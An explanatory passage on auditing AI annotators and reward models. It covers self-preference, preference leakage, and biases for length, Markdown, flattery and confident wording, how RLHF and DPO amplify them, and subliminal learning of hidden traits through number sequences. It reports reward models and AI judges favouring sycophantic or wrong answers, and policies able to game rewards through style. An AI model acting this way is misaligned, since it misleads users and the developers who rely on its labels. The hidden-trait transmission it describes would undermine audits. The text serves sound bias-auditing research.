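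An auditor should find out which model wrote each response and, where possible, what text that model learned from. Li and colleagues found that leakage rose with the share of synthetic text in the training data, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. Many developers don't disclose their training data, so an auditor still needs unrelated annotators to check for leakage.

### Reducing the bias

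Using an annotator from a different family, with no known training link to the models that wrote the responses, removes the most obvious source of self-preference. Other remedies keep the annotator but change how it judges, with mixed results.

Asking the annotator to reason before choosing looked promising in the tests with checkable answers. In mathematics, it reduced harmful self-preference from 59.5% to 27.0% for Qwen2.5-14B and from 71.0% to 56.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. But when Roytburg and colleagues controlled for guessing, they found that the benefits were inconsistent and that reasoning often made Qwen models more biased. Both findings can be true, because reasoning may help an annotator reject wrong answers in general without making it treat its own wrong answers the same way as those from other models.

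Yang and colleagues had annotators choose a winner separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced measured self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four models that strongly favoured their own writing. Most of the improvement came from LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, while the other three models' bias fell by less than 20% on average. The method weights the five qualities equally, which may conflict with the priorities in the annotator's instructions.

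Adjusting the annotator's scores afterward may work better. Li and colleagues tested several remedies with GPT-4 as the annotator, using human-labeled pairs in which one response came from a student of GPT-4. They measured the gap between errors that favored the student and errors that went against it, like the 20-point gap in the worked example. Warning GPT-4 about the bias raised the gap slightly, from 17.8 to 18.3 points, and paraphrasing the responses raised it to 18.7. Having GPT-4 reason lowered it to 15.6. The best method, which used a separate set of examples to estimate the bias and correct the scores, lowered it to 7.3. Those examples must resemble the pairs being audited, because an annotator may favor one student more than another.

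## Measuring preferences for length, formatting and flattery

An annotator may also favor features that are easy to add to a response without improving it, such as extra words, bullet points or praise for the user. The editing test from the section on priority weights can measure such a preference. An auditor changes one feature of a response without changing its content, then has the annotator choose between the original and the edited version. If the annotator usually picks the edited version, the feature caused the preference.

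### Rewriting responses to change one feature

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) tested five features this way: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, then rewrote its answers to have more of that feature. The prompt for length asked for a longer response with no other changes.

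Rewriting tends to introduce other changes, for example in tone. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each altered response again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Changes that GPT-4o makes in every rewrite then largely cancel out. Self-preference should also have little effect, because GPT-4o wrote both versions.

The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, it used research questions about language processing, which call for specific answers. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority choice counted as the human preference. The table shows how often people chose the altered version and how often four reward models did on average.

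| Feature increased | Reward models | People |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below people | About 50% |

The human figures matter because the reward models' rates can be misleading on their own. The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, which looks neutral, but people chose it only a fifth of the time. The reward models' rate for structure looks extreme but matches people's.

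Three AI annotators (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) judged the same pairs and chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people or the reward models did. An auditor should test the annotator itself, because a reward model can have different preferences.

Two judges can choose the altered version equally often but in different pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often the reward models disagreed with the human majority. They disagreed 39.4% of the time on average, with rates of 12.6% for structure, 40.6% for sycophancy, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. Disagreement on sycophancy was high even though the reward models and people chose the sycophantic version at similar rates.

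The researchers also correlated the difference in each feature with the preference. Across the five features, the correlation averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people. For length alone, it was +0.67 for the model and −0.09 for people. These correlations take into account how much the feature changed, so they can't be converted directly into the choice rates in the table.

The paper suggests that reward models pick up such preferences from imbalances in their training data. This explanation fits the preference for structure. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, about a quarter had a list in only one response, and the response with the list was preferred in 65.5% of those pairs. The explanation fits length and vagueness less well, since the longer response was preferred in only about 46% of pairs that differed in length, and the vague one in about 4% of pairs that differed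 in vagueness.

Some of the rewrites also changed more than the intended feature. In one of the paper's examples, the short answer says that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol levels, so it has more information and jargon as well as more words. Changing how vague an answer is always changes its content. An auditor should take a sample of pairs, list the facts in each version, and discard any pair with an unintended difference.

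### Measuring the same preferences on existing pairs

Tests on existing pairs can give very different results from tests on altered ones. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the annotator's choice was below 0.011 for all 21 models. They contrast this with the much larger effects reported in 2023. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same models on altered responses. In 50 pairs, one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, with more elaboration but no new facts. Other pairs had the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, with formatting such as lists and bold text.

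Soumik's score is the share of pairs in which the annotator preferred the altered version minus the share in which it preferred the other. It runs from −1 to 1, and ties count as zero.

| Annotator | Correlation with length, MT-Bench | Score for padding | Score for Markdown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
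| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The correlations are nearly identical, but the padding scores differ widely. This may be because the MT-Bench responses also differ in quality, and an annotator may favor length mainly when two responses are close in quality. A correlation near zero also doesn't prove that an annotator is neutral about length. If the longer responses in a dataset are usually better, a fair annotator will choose them more often, and an annotator whose choices don't correlate with length may be penalizing it.

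An auditor who can't create new pairs can restrict the analysis to pairs that people rated as ties. *AudioJudge* (2025) did this with spoken versions of Chatbot Arena conversations, and all the models it tested significantly favored the longer response. This bias hardly changed the models' rankings, partly because ties made up only about 20% of the data.

Another option, for pairs with trusted labels, comes from *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of annotators that judge answers about images:

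length bias = accuracy when the better response is longer − accuracy when it is shorter.

If an annotator is right on 90% of pairs where the better response is longer and 70% of pairs where it is shorter, its length bias is 20 percentage points. This measure doesn't penalize an annotator for choosing longer responses when they are better, but it assumes the two groups of pairs are about equally difficult.

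### Length-controlled win rates

Concern about length dates from the early use of AI annotators. In 2023, Saito and colleagues described a preference for longer responses even when the content is otherwise equal. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts early experiments in which GPT-4 systematically preferred long answers even when they were wrong.

This was a problem for AlpacaEval, which also ranks models by how often an AI annotator prefers their answers to those of a reference model. A model could move up the ranking by writing more. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version, which fits a logistic regression to the annotator's choices:

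P(model's answer preferred) = σ(θ + φ × tanh(Δ / s) + ψγ).

Here θ is the model's overall advantage over the reference model, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The weight φ measures how strongly length affects the choice. The function tanh levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term allows the model's advantage to vary with the difficulty γ of the prompt. To get the length-controlled win rate, the method sets the length term to zero and averages over the prompts:

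length-controlled win rate = average of σ(θ + ψγ).

Suppose θ is 0.2, φ is 1, and the last term is zero. On a prompt where the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, the predicted win rate is σ(0.2 + 0.76) = 72%. Without the length term, it is σ(0.2) = 55%.

The change made the benchmark harder to manipulate through verbosity and brought its rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena's human voters. In an audit, though, φ can capture part of a real preference for detail, because detailed answers tend to be longer.

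Hu and colleagues argue that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information. They divide a response's appeal into its desirability, which doesn't depend on length, and its amount of information, which does. Their version of the benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length instead of adjusting the win rate afterward.

### When a longer answer is better

An annotator may be right to prefer longer answers, because they can include steps, warnings or exceptions that the user needs. The auditor therefore has to find out whether the annotator rewards the added information or length itself.

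Soumik paired the padding test with a second test that compared a full answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. An annotator that judges only by length should choose the longer response in both tests. One that judges by quality should choose the full answer in the second test but not the padded one in the first, and one that is indifferent to length and quality should show no preference in either.

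All five models chose the full answer at least 88% of the time, so they could all recognize the more complete one. Llama and the two Gemini models also preferred padding, while GPT-4o and Claude did not. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs, so it is weak evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so an auditor should rerun the test on the current annotator.

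Mathematics allows a cleaner test because an answer can get longer and stay correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a correct and a wrong answer to grade-school math problems. The correct answer averaged 171 words in its concise version and 477 in its verbose version. A model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise but usually chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias, preferring the wrong answer more often when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for length, which seems to have overcorrected it.

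For open-ended questions, an auditor can write three versions of an answer: a short one, a padded one, and one as long as the padded one but with information the user needs in place of the padding. The auditor can generate the padding with the prompt from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), which calls for on-topic but "semantically redundant" text with no new information.

Suppose the annotator prefers the padded version to the short one 60% of the time, and the informative version to the short one 85% of the time. In log-odds, these preferences are 0.41 and 1.73, so length alone accounts for a little under a quarter of the informative version's advantage. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that the annotator will choose the informative version over the padded one σ(1.73 − 0.41) = 79% of the time. Having the annotator compare those two versions directly shows whether the estimate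 holds.

The information a user needs depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water at sea level probably doesn't need a history of the thermometer, even an accurate one. A person who hasn't seen the annotator's labels should decide what each user needs before the auditor writes the versions.

The added information must also be correct. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, the annotators were more than 65% accurate on a benchmark where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. The original mix had hidden how much the annotators relied on informativeness.

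### Lists, bold text and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate than length. A simple program can delete emojis or bold markup without changing any words. Converting a list to prose usually takes some rewriting, so the auditor should check those pairs by hand.

Both people and models have shown preferences for lists, links, bold text and emojis. In MultiPref, for example, both GPT-4-Turbo and people favored bold and italics, but the responses also differed in other ways, so those results don't show how much of the preference the formatting caused.

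Soumik's Markdown scores are better evidence of cause, and they are large for every model except GPT-4o. Two people judged 30 of the pairs to test whether humans share the preference. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four models. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 15 points, which matters most for the comparison with the model at 73%.

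These results seem to conflict with those of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose human judges liked structure about as much as the reward models did. But Soumik compared Markdown with plain prose, while Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make an answer more structured, which may also have made it better organized. An auditor should therefore test lists, headings, bold text and emojis separately, and report the results by type of prompt, because numbered steps can help someone following a recipe but add little to a condolence note.

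*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used Chatbot Arena votes to build a test from pairs where style and human preference conflict. Five reward models agreed with the voters on only 20% to 51% of pairs. Agreement was low partly because of how the pairs were chosen, since any model that responds to style will score badly on such a test. The result shows that style can outweigh whatever the voters valued, but not how often this happens in ordinary data.

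### Flattery and confidence

People also reward flattery, though only slightly. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* analyzed 49,383 votes in which people talked to two anonymous models and picked a winner. Language models scored the conversations for sycophancy, length and how well they achieved the user's goal. The odds ratios below show how a model's odds of winning changed with each one-standard-deviation increase in a feature.

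| Feature | Without adjustment | Adjusted for model strength |
|---|---:|---:|
| Achieving the user's goal | 1.49 | 1.28 |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

An odds ratio of 1.12 means that the more sycophantic of two otherwise equal responses wins about 53% of the time. Without the adjustment, it would appear to win 57% of the time, because some of the apparent reward for sycophancy came from differences between the models. An auditor who uses regression should therefore control for which model wrote each response.

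The annotators tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues had a much stronger preference for flattery, but the figures may not measure sycophancy in the full sense. The rewriting prompt asked for a more agreeable response that validated the user's perspective, and such a response can still be accurate. To test whether an annotator will choose agreement over accuracy, the auditor needs questions in which the user states something false, each with two equally friendly responses, one that corrects the mistake and one that agrees with it.

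The auditor should also show the annotator the same two responses after a question in which the user holds the correct view instead. If the annotator chooses the false answer only when the user believes it, the user's opinion caused the error. If it chooses the false answer both times, the error probably comes from a lack of knowledge. A positive weight on sycophancy, like the one fitted to Gemma's rankings, is a good reason to run this test.

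Reward models and people can also favor confident wording that doesn't improve an answer. Fein and colleagues added phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure" to answers they knew to be right or wrong. All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. People share some of this preference. In Prolific's data, the response with better-calibrated confidence was slightly less likely to win, with an odds ratio of 0.91.

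### Reporting the excess over people

Because people share some of these preferences, the main figure to report is how much stronger the annotator's preference is than people's on the same pairs. In log-odds, which use the same scale as the priority weights,

excess = log-odds that the annotator picks the altered version − log-odds that people pick it.

Reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people chose it 33.7% of the time. The difference in log-odds is 0.41 − (−0.68) = 1.09, so the odds of choosing the longer version were about three times as high for the reward models as for people.

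The rates for reward models and people should come from the same number of votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared each reward model's single choice with the majority choice of three people, and taking a majority moves a rate further from 50%. If each person independently chose the longer version 39% of the time, the majority would choose it about 34% of the time. The human rate for length is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 44%, because only 89 pairs remained after the researchers removed ties and split votes.

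The human baseline has to come from the dataset being audited, because even the direction of human preference can change between datasets. People usually rejected added length in the rewritten pairs, and length made little difference in Prolific's votes. In MultiPref, however, people clearly favored verbose responses, and the non-experts did so almost as strongly as GPT-4-Turbo.

A preference can be harmful even when the excess is small. If people and the annotator both choose a flattering falsehood 60% of the time, the excess is zero, but the labels still reward the falsehood. The auditor should therefore report the annotator's own rate alongside the excess, and judge the labels against the facts when a question has a correct answer.

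## Testing whether the biases reach the trained model

An annotator's preference for length or flattery matters most if the trained model picks it up. The labels either train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy, or train the policy directly through DPO. A preference can shrink, grow or reverse during training, so measuring it in the labels doesn't tell an auditor how strong it will be in the policy.

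### How a small preference can grow

Suppose an annotator picks the response that praises the user in 60% of otherwise equal pairs. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so a reward model that fits these labels exactly gives praise a reward gap of ln 1.5 = 0.405. At the exact optimum described in the first section, training multiplies the odds of a response with praise by exp(0.405/β), where β is the price of moving away from the starting model. If 20% of the starting model's responses contain praise, the results are:

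| β | Odds multiplied by | Responses with praise after training |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 94% |

With a low β, a preference that decided only 60% of the labels can therefore appear in nearly every response. The calculation assumes that praise is unrelated to everything else the reward model scores and that training reaches the optimum, but neither assumption is quite true in practice.

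Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a more general result that doesn't need the first assumption. Write p for the share of the starting model's responses that show some behavior. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among those responses, m₀ the average among the rest, and Z the average over all responses. Then

change in share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

(Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger β in their paper means stronger optimization.) In the example with β at 1, m₁ is 1.5 times m₀, and the formula gives 0.16 × 0.5 / 1.1 = 0.073, the rise from 20% to 27%. The behavior becomes more common if and only if m₁ is larger than m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the starting model almost never or almost always shows the behavior, which limits how much moderate training can change the behavior's frequency.

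When optimization is weak, the direction of the change depends on which group of responses has the higher average reward. Strong optimization gives more influence to the few responses with the highest scores. Suppose every response without praise scores 0.5, while 90% of responses with praise score 0 and the other 10% score 1.5. Praise then has the lower average reward, and under weak optimization (β = 1) its share falls from 20% to 17%. Under strong optimization (β = 0.1), its share rises to more than 99% because of the rare high scores. An auditor should therefore compare the top scores in each group as well as the averages.

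Shapira and colleagues also traced the reward gap to the labels. For sycophancy, the relevant pairs contain one response that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels, the average reward favors agreement exactly when the annotator's log-odds of choosing agreement, averaged over these pairs, are positive. This average can be negative even when the annotator chooses agreement more than half the time. For example, an annotator that chooses agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth has an overall rate of 54%, but its average log-odds are about −0.09, so the reward slightly favors correction.

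To test whether biases in reward affect behavior, the researchers used prompts in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, and public reward models scored all 128. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled N ordinary responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. A larger N made the selected response more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the average reward favored agreement, and less likely on the rest.

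An auditor can start with best-of-N because it needs only a reward model and no further training. But this experiment began with reward models that were already trained, so it doesn't show that their preference for agreement came from the labels.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback from rules or models could avoid the biases of human annotators. That would help only if the AI annotator has a weaker preference for agreement than people do. The three AI annotators that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested had a much stronger one.

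### Biases that don't come from the labels

A reward model can keep some of the preferences of the language model it was built from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* tested ten leading reward models by having each score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 variations of prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success," while those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love." The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction training.

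The researchers then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with the same data and settings. On one dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. On a second dataset, largely closing the gap took about 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs.

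These results show that an auditor can't attribute every preference of a reward model to the annotator. If a reward model favors warmth and the labels don't, its base model is a likely source. The results concern one-word answers, and the researchers trained no policies, so the results don't show how much of the difference would appear in ordinary conversation.

Other biases appear in reward models whose developers tried to prevent them. Fein and colleagues, whose tests of length and hedging appear in the previous section, also measured sycophancy. They kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user made no suggestion. They then added a user suggestion, either correct or wrong, and counted how often the reward model scored the suggested answer highest.

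| Reward model | Favors the user's correct answer | Favors the user's wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 95.9% | 23.7% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 89.3% | 30.8% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 84.0% | 43.1% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 99.6% | 58.3% |
| DeBERTa | 60.2% | 63.3% |

The right-hand column should be close to zero, since each reward model had already identified the correct answer without the user's suggestion. The three Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different base models, and their rates range from 23.7% to 43.1%. Similar training data can therefore produce quite different levels of sycophancy.

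Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depended on the position of the correct answer in a list of options, and on how closely a response resembled a particular language model's writing. They measured resemblance by comparing the text's probability under that model with its probability under several others. The correlation between resemblance and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but it was between 0.2 and 0.4 for some combinations of reward model and writing style. A policy could earn a higher reward by imitating such a style without improving its answers.

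The study did not examine what models learn during reinforcement learning, so whether policies do so is unknown. For position, hedging and writing style, it provides evidence only about the reward model. A bias that is obvious in specially written pairs may also have less influence on the responses a policy actually produces. Among 64 candidate responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged just 0.10 in absolute value.

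### Changing only the annotator

To find out how an annotator's labels affect the trained model, an auditor can train three policies with the same starting model, prompts, response pairs and training settings, changing only the labels. One policy learns from the audited annotator's labels, another from an unrelated annotator's labels, and the third from random labels. The auditor then measures the feature of interest in each policy's responses to new prompts.

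Suppose 20% of the starting model's responses contain unwarranted praise, and training produces these results:

| Labels used for training | Responses with unwarranted praise |
|---|---:|
| Random | 21% |
| Unrelated annotator | 24% |
| Audited annotator | 33% |

One point of the 13-point rise under the audited annotator also occurs with random labels, so it probably comes from the training procedure or chance. Another three points also occur with an unrelated annotator, perhaps because the better responses in these pairs happened to contain more praise. The remaining nine points are the best estimate of what the audited annotator adds.

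The random-label run is especially useful when training includes a separate reward model. Random labels contain no preference to learn, so a consistent shift in the policy may come from something the reward model kept from its base model. Repeating the runs with a reward model built on a different base would help confirm this.

The measurement shouldn't depend on any of the annotators. Word counts are enough to measure length, and questions with known answers can measure sycophancy. For qualities that need judgment, the auditor can use people or a grader whose accuracy people have checked. To detect a rise from 20% to 27% with 80% power, the auditor needs about 570 responses from each policy. The auditor also needs to repeat each training run with different random seeds, because two runs on identical labels can produce somewhat different policies.

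Only the pairs on which two annotators disagree can cause a difference between the policies trained on their labels. If they agree on 95% of the labels, similar policies are weak evidence that the audited annotator is unbiased, because the two annotators may share the bias. The auditor should report the agreement rate and, if it is high, add pairs that separate the suspected bias from quality.

### What direct comparisons have found

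Few published studies compare policies trained on different AI annotators' labels. In 2024, Lee and colleagues compared RLAIF with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Like much of the later work, their study focused on whether cheaper labels can produce an equally capable model, rather than on which of the annotator's priorities the model learns.

An experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* is one of the closest matches to the design above. The researchers took pairs in which one response came from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and the other from a version with 1.5 billion. They labeled each pair twice, once with GPT-4o and once by the rule that the larger model's response is better. The two labels agreed on 80.5% of pairs. They then trained the same starting model on each set of labels with DPO.

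The policies had similar average scores on 11 benchmarks, 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with the rule's, but the one trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote responses about 200 characters longer. It also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (62.4 compared with 57.7), and slightly worse on mathematics. Both policies were trained on the same pairs, so the extra length is evidence that an annotator's preference can reach the policy. But the comparison was with a rule, not a second annotator, and there was no run on random labels, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o rewards length more than other models do.

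Benchmark scores can easily miss such differences. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) used AI evaluators to select a small training set, then changed the evaluator's model family or its rubric. The new selections overlapped with the original by 71.4% to 84.7%, yet MT-Bench scores stayed between 7.45 and 7.48, and scores on an instruction-following test stayed between 56.6 and 57.0. It did not test the trained models for bias. Two models with the same scores could still differ in how often they flatter users or refuse requests, so an audit has to measure those behaviors directly.

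### Changing the annotator's instructions

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, kept the same annotator and changed only its rubric to test whether harmless-sounding instructions could make a policy more sycophantic. They searched a list of 3,602 values for ones likely to have this effect and chose 20, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote two rubrics for each value, one prioritizing it and one prioritizing its opposite.

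Some of the rubrics rewarded sycophancy, although the prompt for writing them did not mention it. The one for social harmony favored responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric, using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt. An AI judge scored the responses during training, without a fixed set of preference pairs.

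After 1,000 steps, policies trained with rubrics that emphasized a value agreed inappropriately with the user in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The difference had the same sign for all 20 values. It also grew during training:

| Training steps | Gap between emphasized and opposite rubrics (percentage points) |
|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.34 |
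| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The gap was still growing when training ended, so a longer run might have produced a larger effect. Supportiveness had the largest difference of any single value, at 6.0 points. The test separated sycophancy from justified agreement by recording in advance whether each user's claim was valid. The AI grader matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 examples.

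This is good evidence that a change in the annotator's priorities can reach the policy. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens by accident, because the researchers chose the values for their likely effect. When they picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions. The experiment also covers only one small model.

In the same study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for sycophancy in three datasets of human preferences. In HH-RLHF, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But on invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. They did not train models on these labels, so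 they did not test whether the preferences in the human data carry over to a trained model.

### Adding a known bias to the labels

An auditor can also start with a set of labels, add a known amount of bias and measure how much of it reaches the policy. Gaebler and colleagues did this with gender stereotypes, in a separate experiment from the one on Claude's constitution. Their models read a description of a person and recommended one of two jobs, one in which at least 90% of workers were women and one in which at most 10% were. Each description appeared once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and was otherwise identical.

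The researchers began with preference labels from the model they planned to train. They then took each label that went against the stereotype and flipped it with probability q, which they raised from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Without any flips, 52% to 58% of the labels matched the stereotype, depending on the model. At q = 0.2 the expected share is about 62% to 66%, and at q = 1 every label matched.

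They fine-tuned five ordinary reward models on 400 of these pairs at each level of bias. They also refitted their rubric-based reward, the weighted sum of 89 scores described in the section on instructions. They then used each reward to choose the better of two responses for 2,000 new prompts, and trained a policy to imitate the chosen responses.

With ordinary reward models, the policies recommended stereotyped jobs substantially more often as the bias in the labels increased. They also became more likely to choose a film that people of the named person's gender had rated more highly, even though the biased labels concerned only jobs. A developer who tested only job recommendations would therefore miss part of what the policy had learned. With rubric-based rewards, the job and film rates both changed little. The pattern was similar for all three models in the study.

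The rubric-based reward limits the bias because none of its items records which gender benefits from a response. One item measures whether a response treats people differently by gender, so the reward can penalize unequal treatment, but it can't directly favor the stereotype. It could still learn the bias through other items that correlate with it.

Differences in the training data may explain part of the rubric-based reward's advantage. It learned from 200 of the biased hiring pairs and about 600 unaltered rankings from other tasks, which could have diluted the bias. The ordinary reward models had earlier preference training, but their fine-tuning in this experiment used only hiring pairs. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of reward on the same mixture of data.

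The policies also learned by imitating selected responses, with one training run per setting. Reinforcement learning could amplify the bias more, because the policy would keep producing new responses and moving toward those with high scores. An auditor who expects the developer to use reinforcement learning should run the final test with it.

The same method works for other biases. An auditor who suspects that an annotator favors long responses can flip a growing share of its labels toward the longer response and train a policy on each resulting set of labels. The results show how sensitive the policy is to the bias and whether the amount measured in the original labels is enough to affect it meaningfully.

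### When the training pairs leave little to learn

An annotator's values may have little effect on the trained model if the paired responses express similar values. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models through post-training by asking them 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each response as supporting, opposing or neutral. Its classifications agreed with human judgment 92% of the time in a check of 100 examples.

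The largest changes came before preference training, when the models learned to imitate example conversations. On immigration, one Llama model's share of neutral responses rose by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of this stage. Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with AI labels, using PPO, DPO and SimPO. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that relies on a reward model, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not compare the model being trained with its starting version. The table shows how each method changed the shares of supporting and opposing responses, in percentage points.

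| Topic | PPO: support, oppose | DPO: support, oppose | SimPO: support, oppose |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abortion | +5, +1 | +7, +6 | +11, 0 |
| Immigration | +11, 0 | +2, +10 | +18, −1 |
| Climate change | +20, −1 | +1, +10 | +27, −3 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these changes minimal and attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses expressed nearly the same mix of values. But "minimal" fits some cells better than others, since a 27-point rise in support is large enough for users to notice.

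An auditor should also use the developer's own training method, because a test with DPO may not predict what PPO will do with the same labels. On immigration and climate change, PPO and SimPO mainly increased support, while DPO mainly increased opposition, even though all three used the same preference data. On a synthetic dataset whose paired responses clearly differed in values, DPO amplified the preferred values, PPO hardly changed the model, and SimPO acted more slowly.

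### How far self-preference has been followed

There is stronger evidence that self-preference passes from labels to a trained judge than to a policy. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) trained a small Mistral model to judge responses, using preference labels and written feedback from GPT-4. This judge was more accurate on standard tests than one trained with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the teacher, but it ranked GPT-4's responses too highly.

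To separate the effect of the labels from that of the written feedback, the researchers also trained judges only on examples where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo had chosen the same response, so only the feedback differed. They concluded that both contribute to the bias. A reward model trained on GPT-4's labels alone might therefore inherit less of it than these judges did.

The study did not use the judges to train a policy. The preference leakage experiments come closer, but they don't show which features the students acquired, only that students trained with DPO on a model's choices did slightly better when that model judged them. In a direct test, two annotators would label the same pairs of responses. One response in each pair would be by the first annotator, and the other would be of similar quality but by another model. The auditor would train a policy on each set of labels, then use a text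 classifier to check whether the first policy's writing had moved closer to the first annotator's.

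## Testing for traits that leave no visible trace in the data

An auditor can test for length, flattery or gender stereotypes because people can recognize them in a response. But a model can also pick up a trait from data that contains no reference to it, an effect called subliminal learning. Neither reading the preference pairs nor inferring written principles from them would reveal such a trait.

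### How numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2025, and Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated their experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student never saw the instruction about cats, but it became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal.

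The instruction slightly changes the probability of every number the teacher writes. One sequence reveals almost nothing, but thousands of them together can identify the instruction, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. Let s* be the teacher's instruction. If a copy of the model predicts the teacher's outputs under some other instruction s, its average loss is

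loss(s) = constant + average KL(p(y | x, s*) ‖ p(y | x, s)),

where p(y | x, s) is the probability of output y given prompt x and instruction s. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero when s is the teacher's own instruction. Under mild conditions no other instruction brings it to zero, so with unlimited data the teacher's instruction fits best.

Even if the data identifies the trait, the student may not acquire it. Transfer is most reliable when the teacher and student start from the same weights. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) recounts a result of Cloud and colleagues that, from shared starting weights, a small training step on any of the teacher's outputs either moves the student toward the teacher or has no effect in that direction.

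The training method also matters. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights fixed. A setting called the rank determines how much the addition can change. In one experiment, the student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. Without the system prompt used in training, it did so in only 12.9%. The effect was weaker at very low and very high ranks, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

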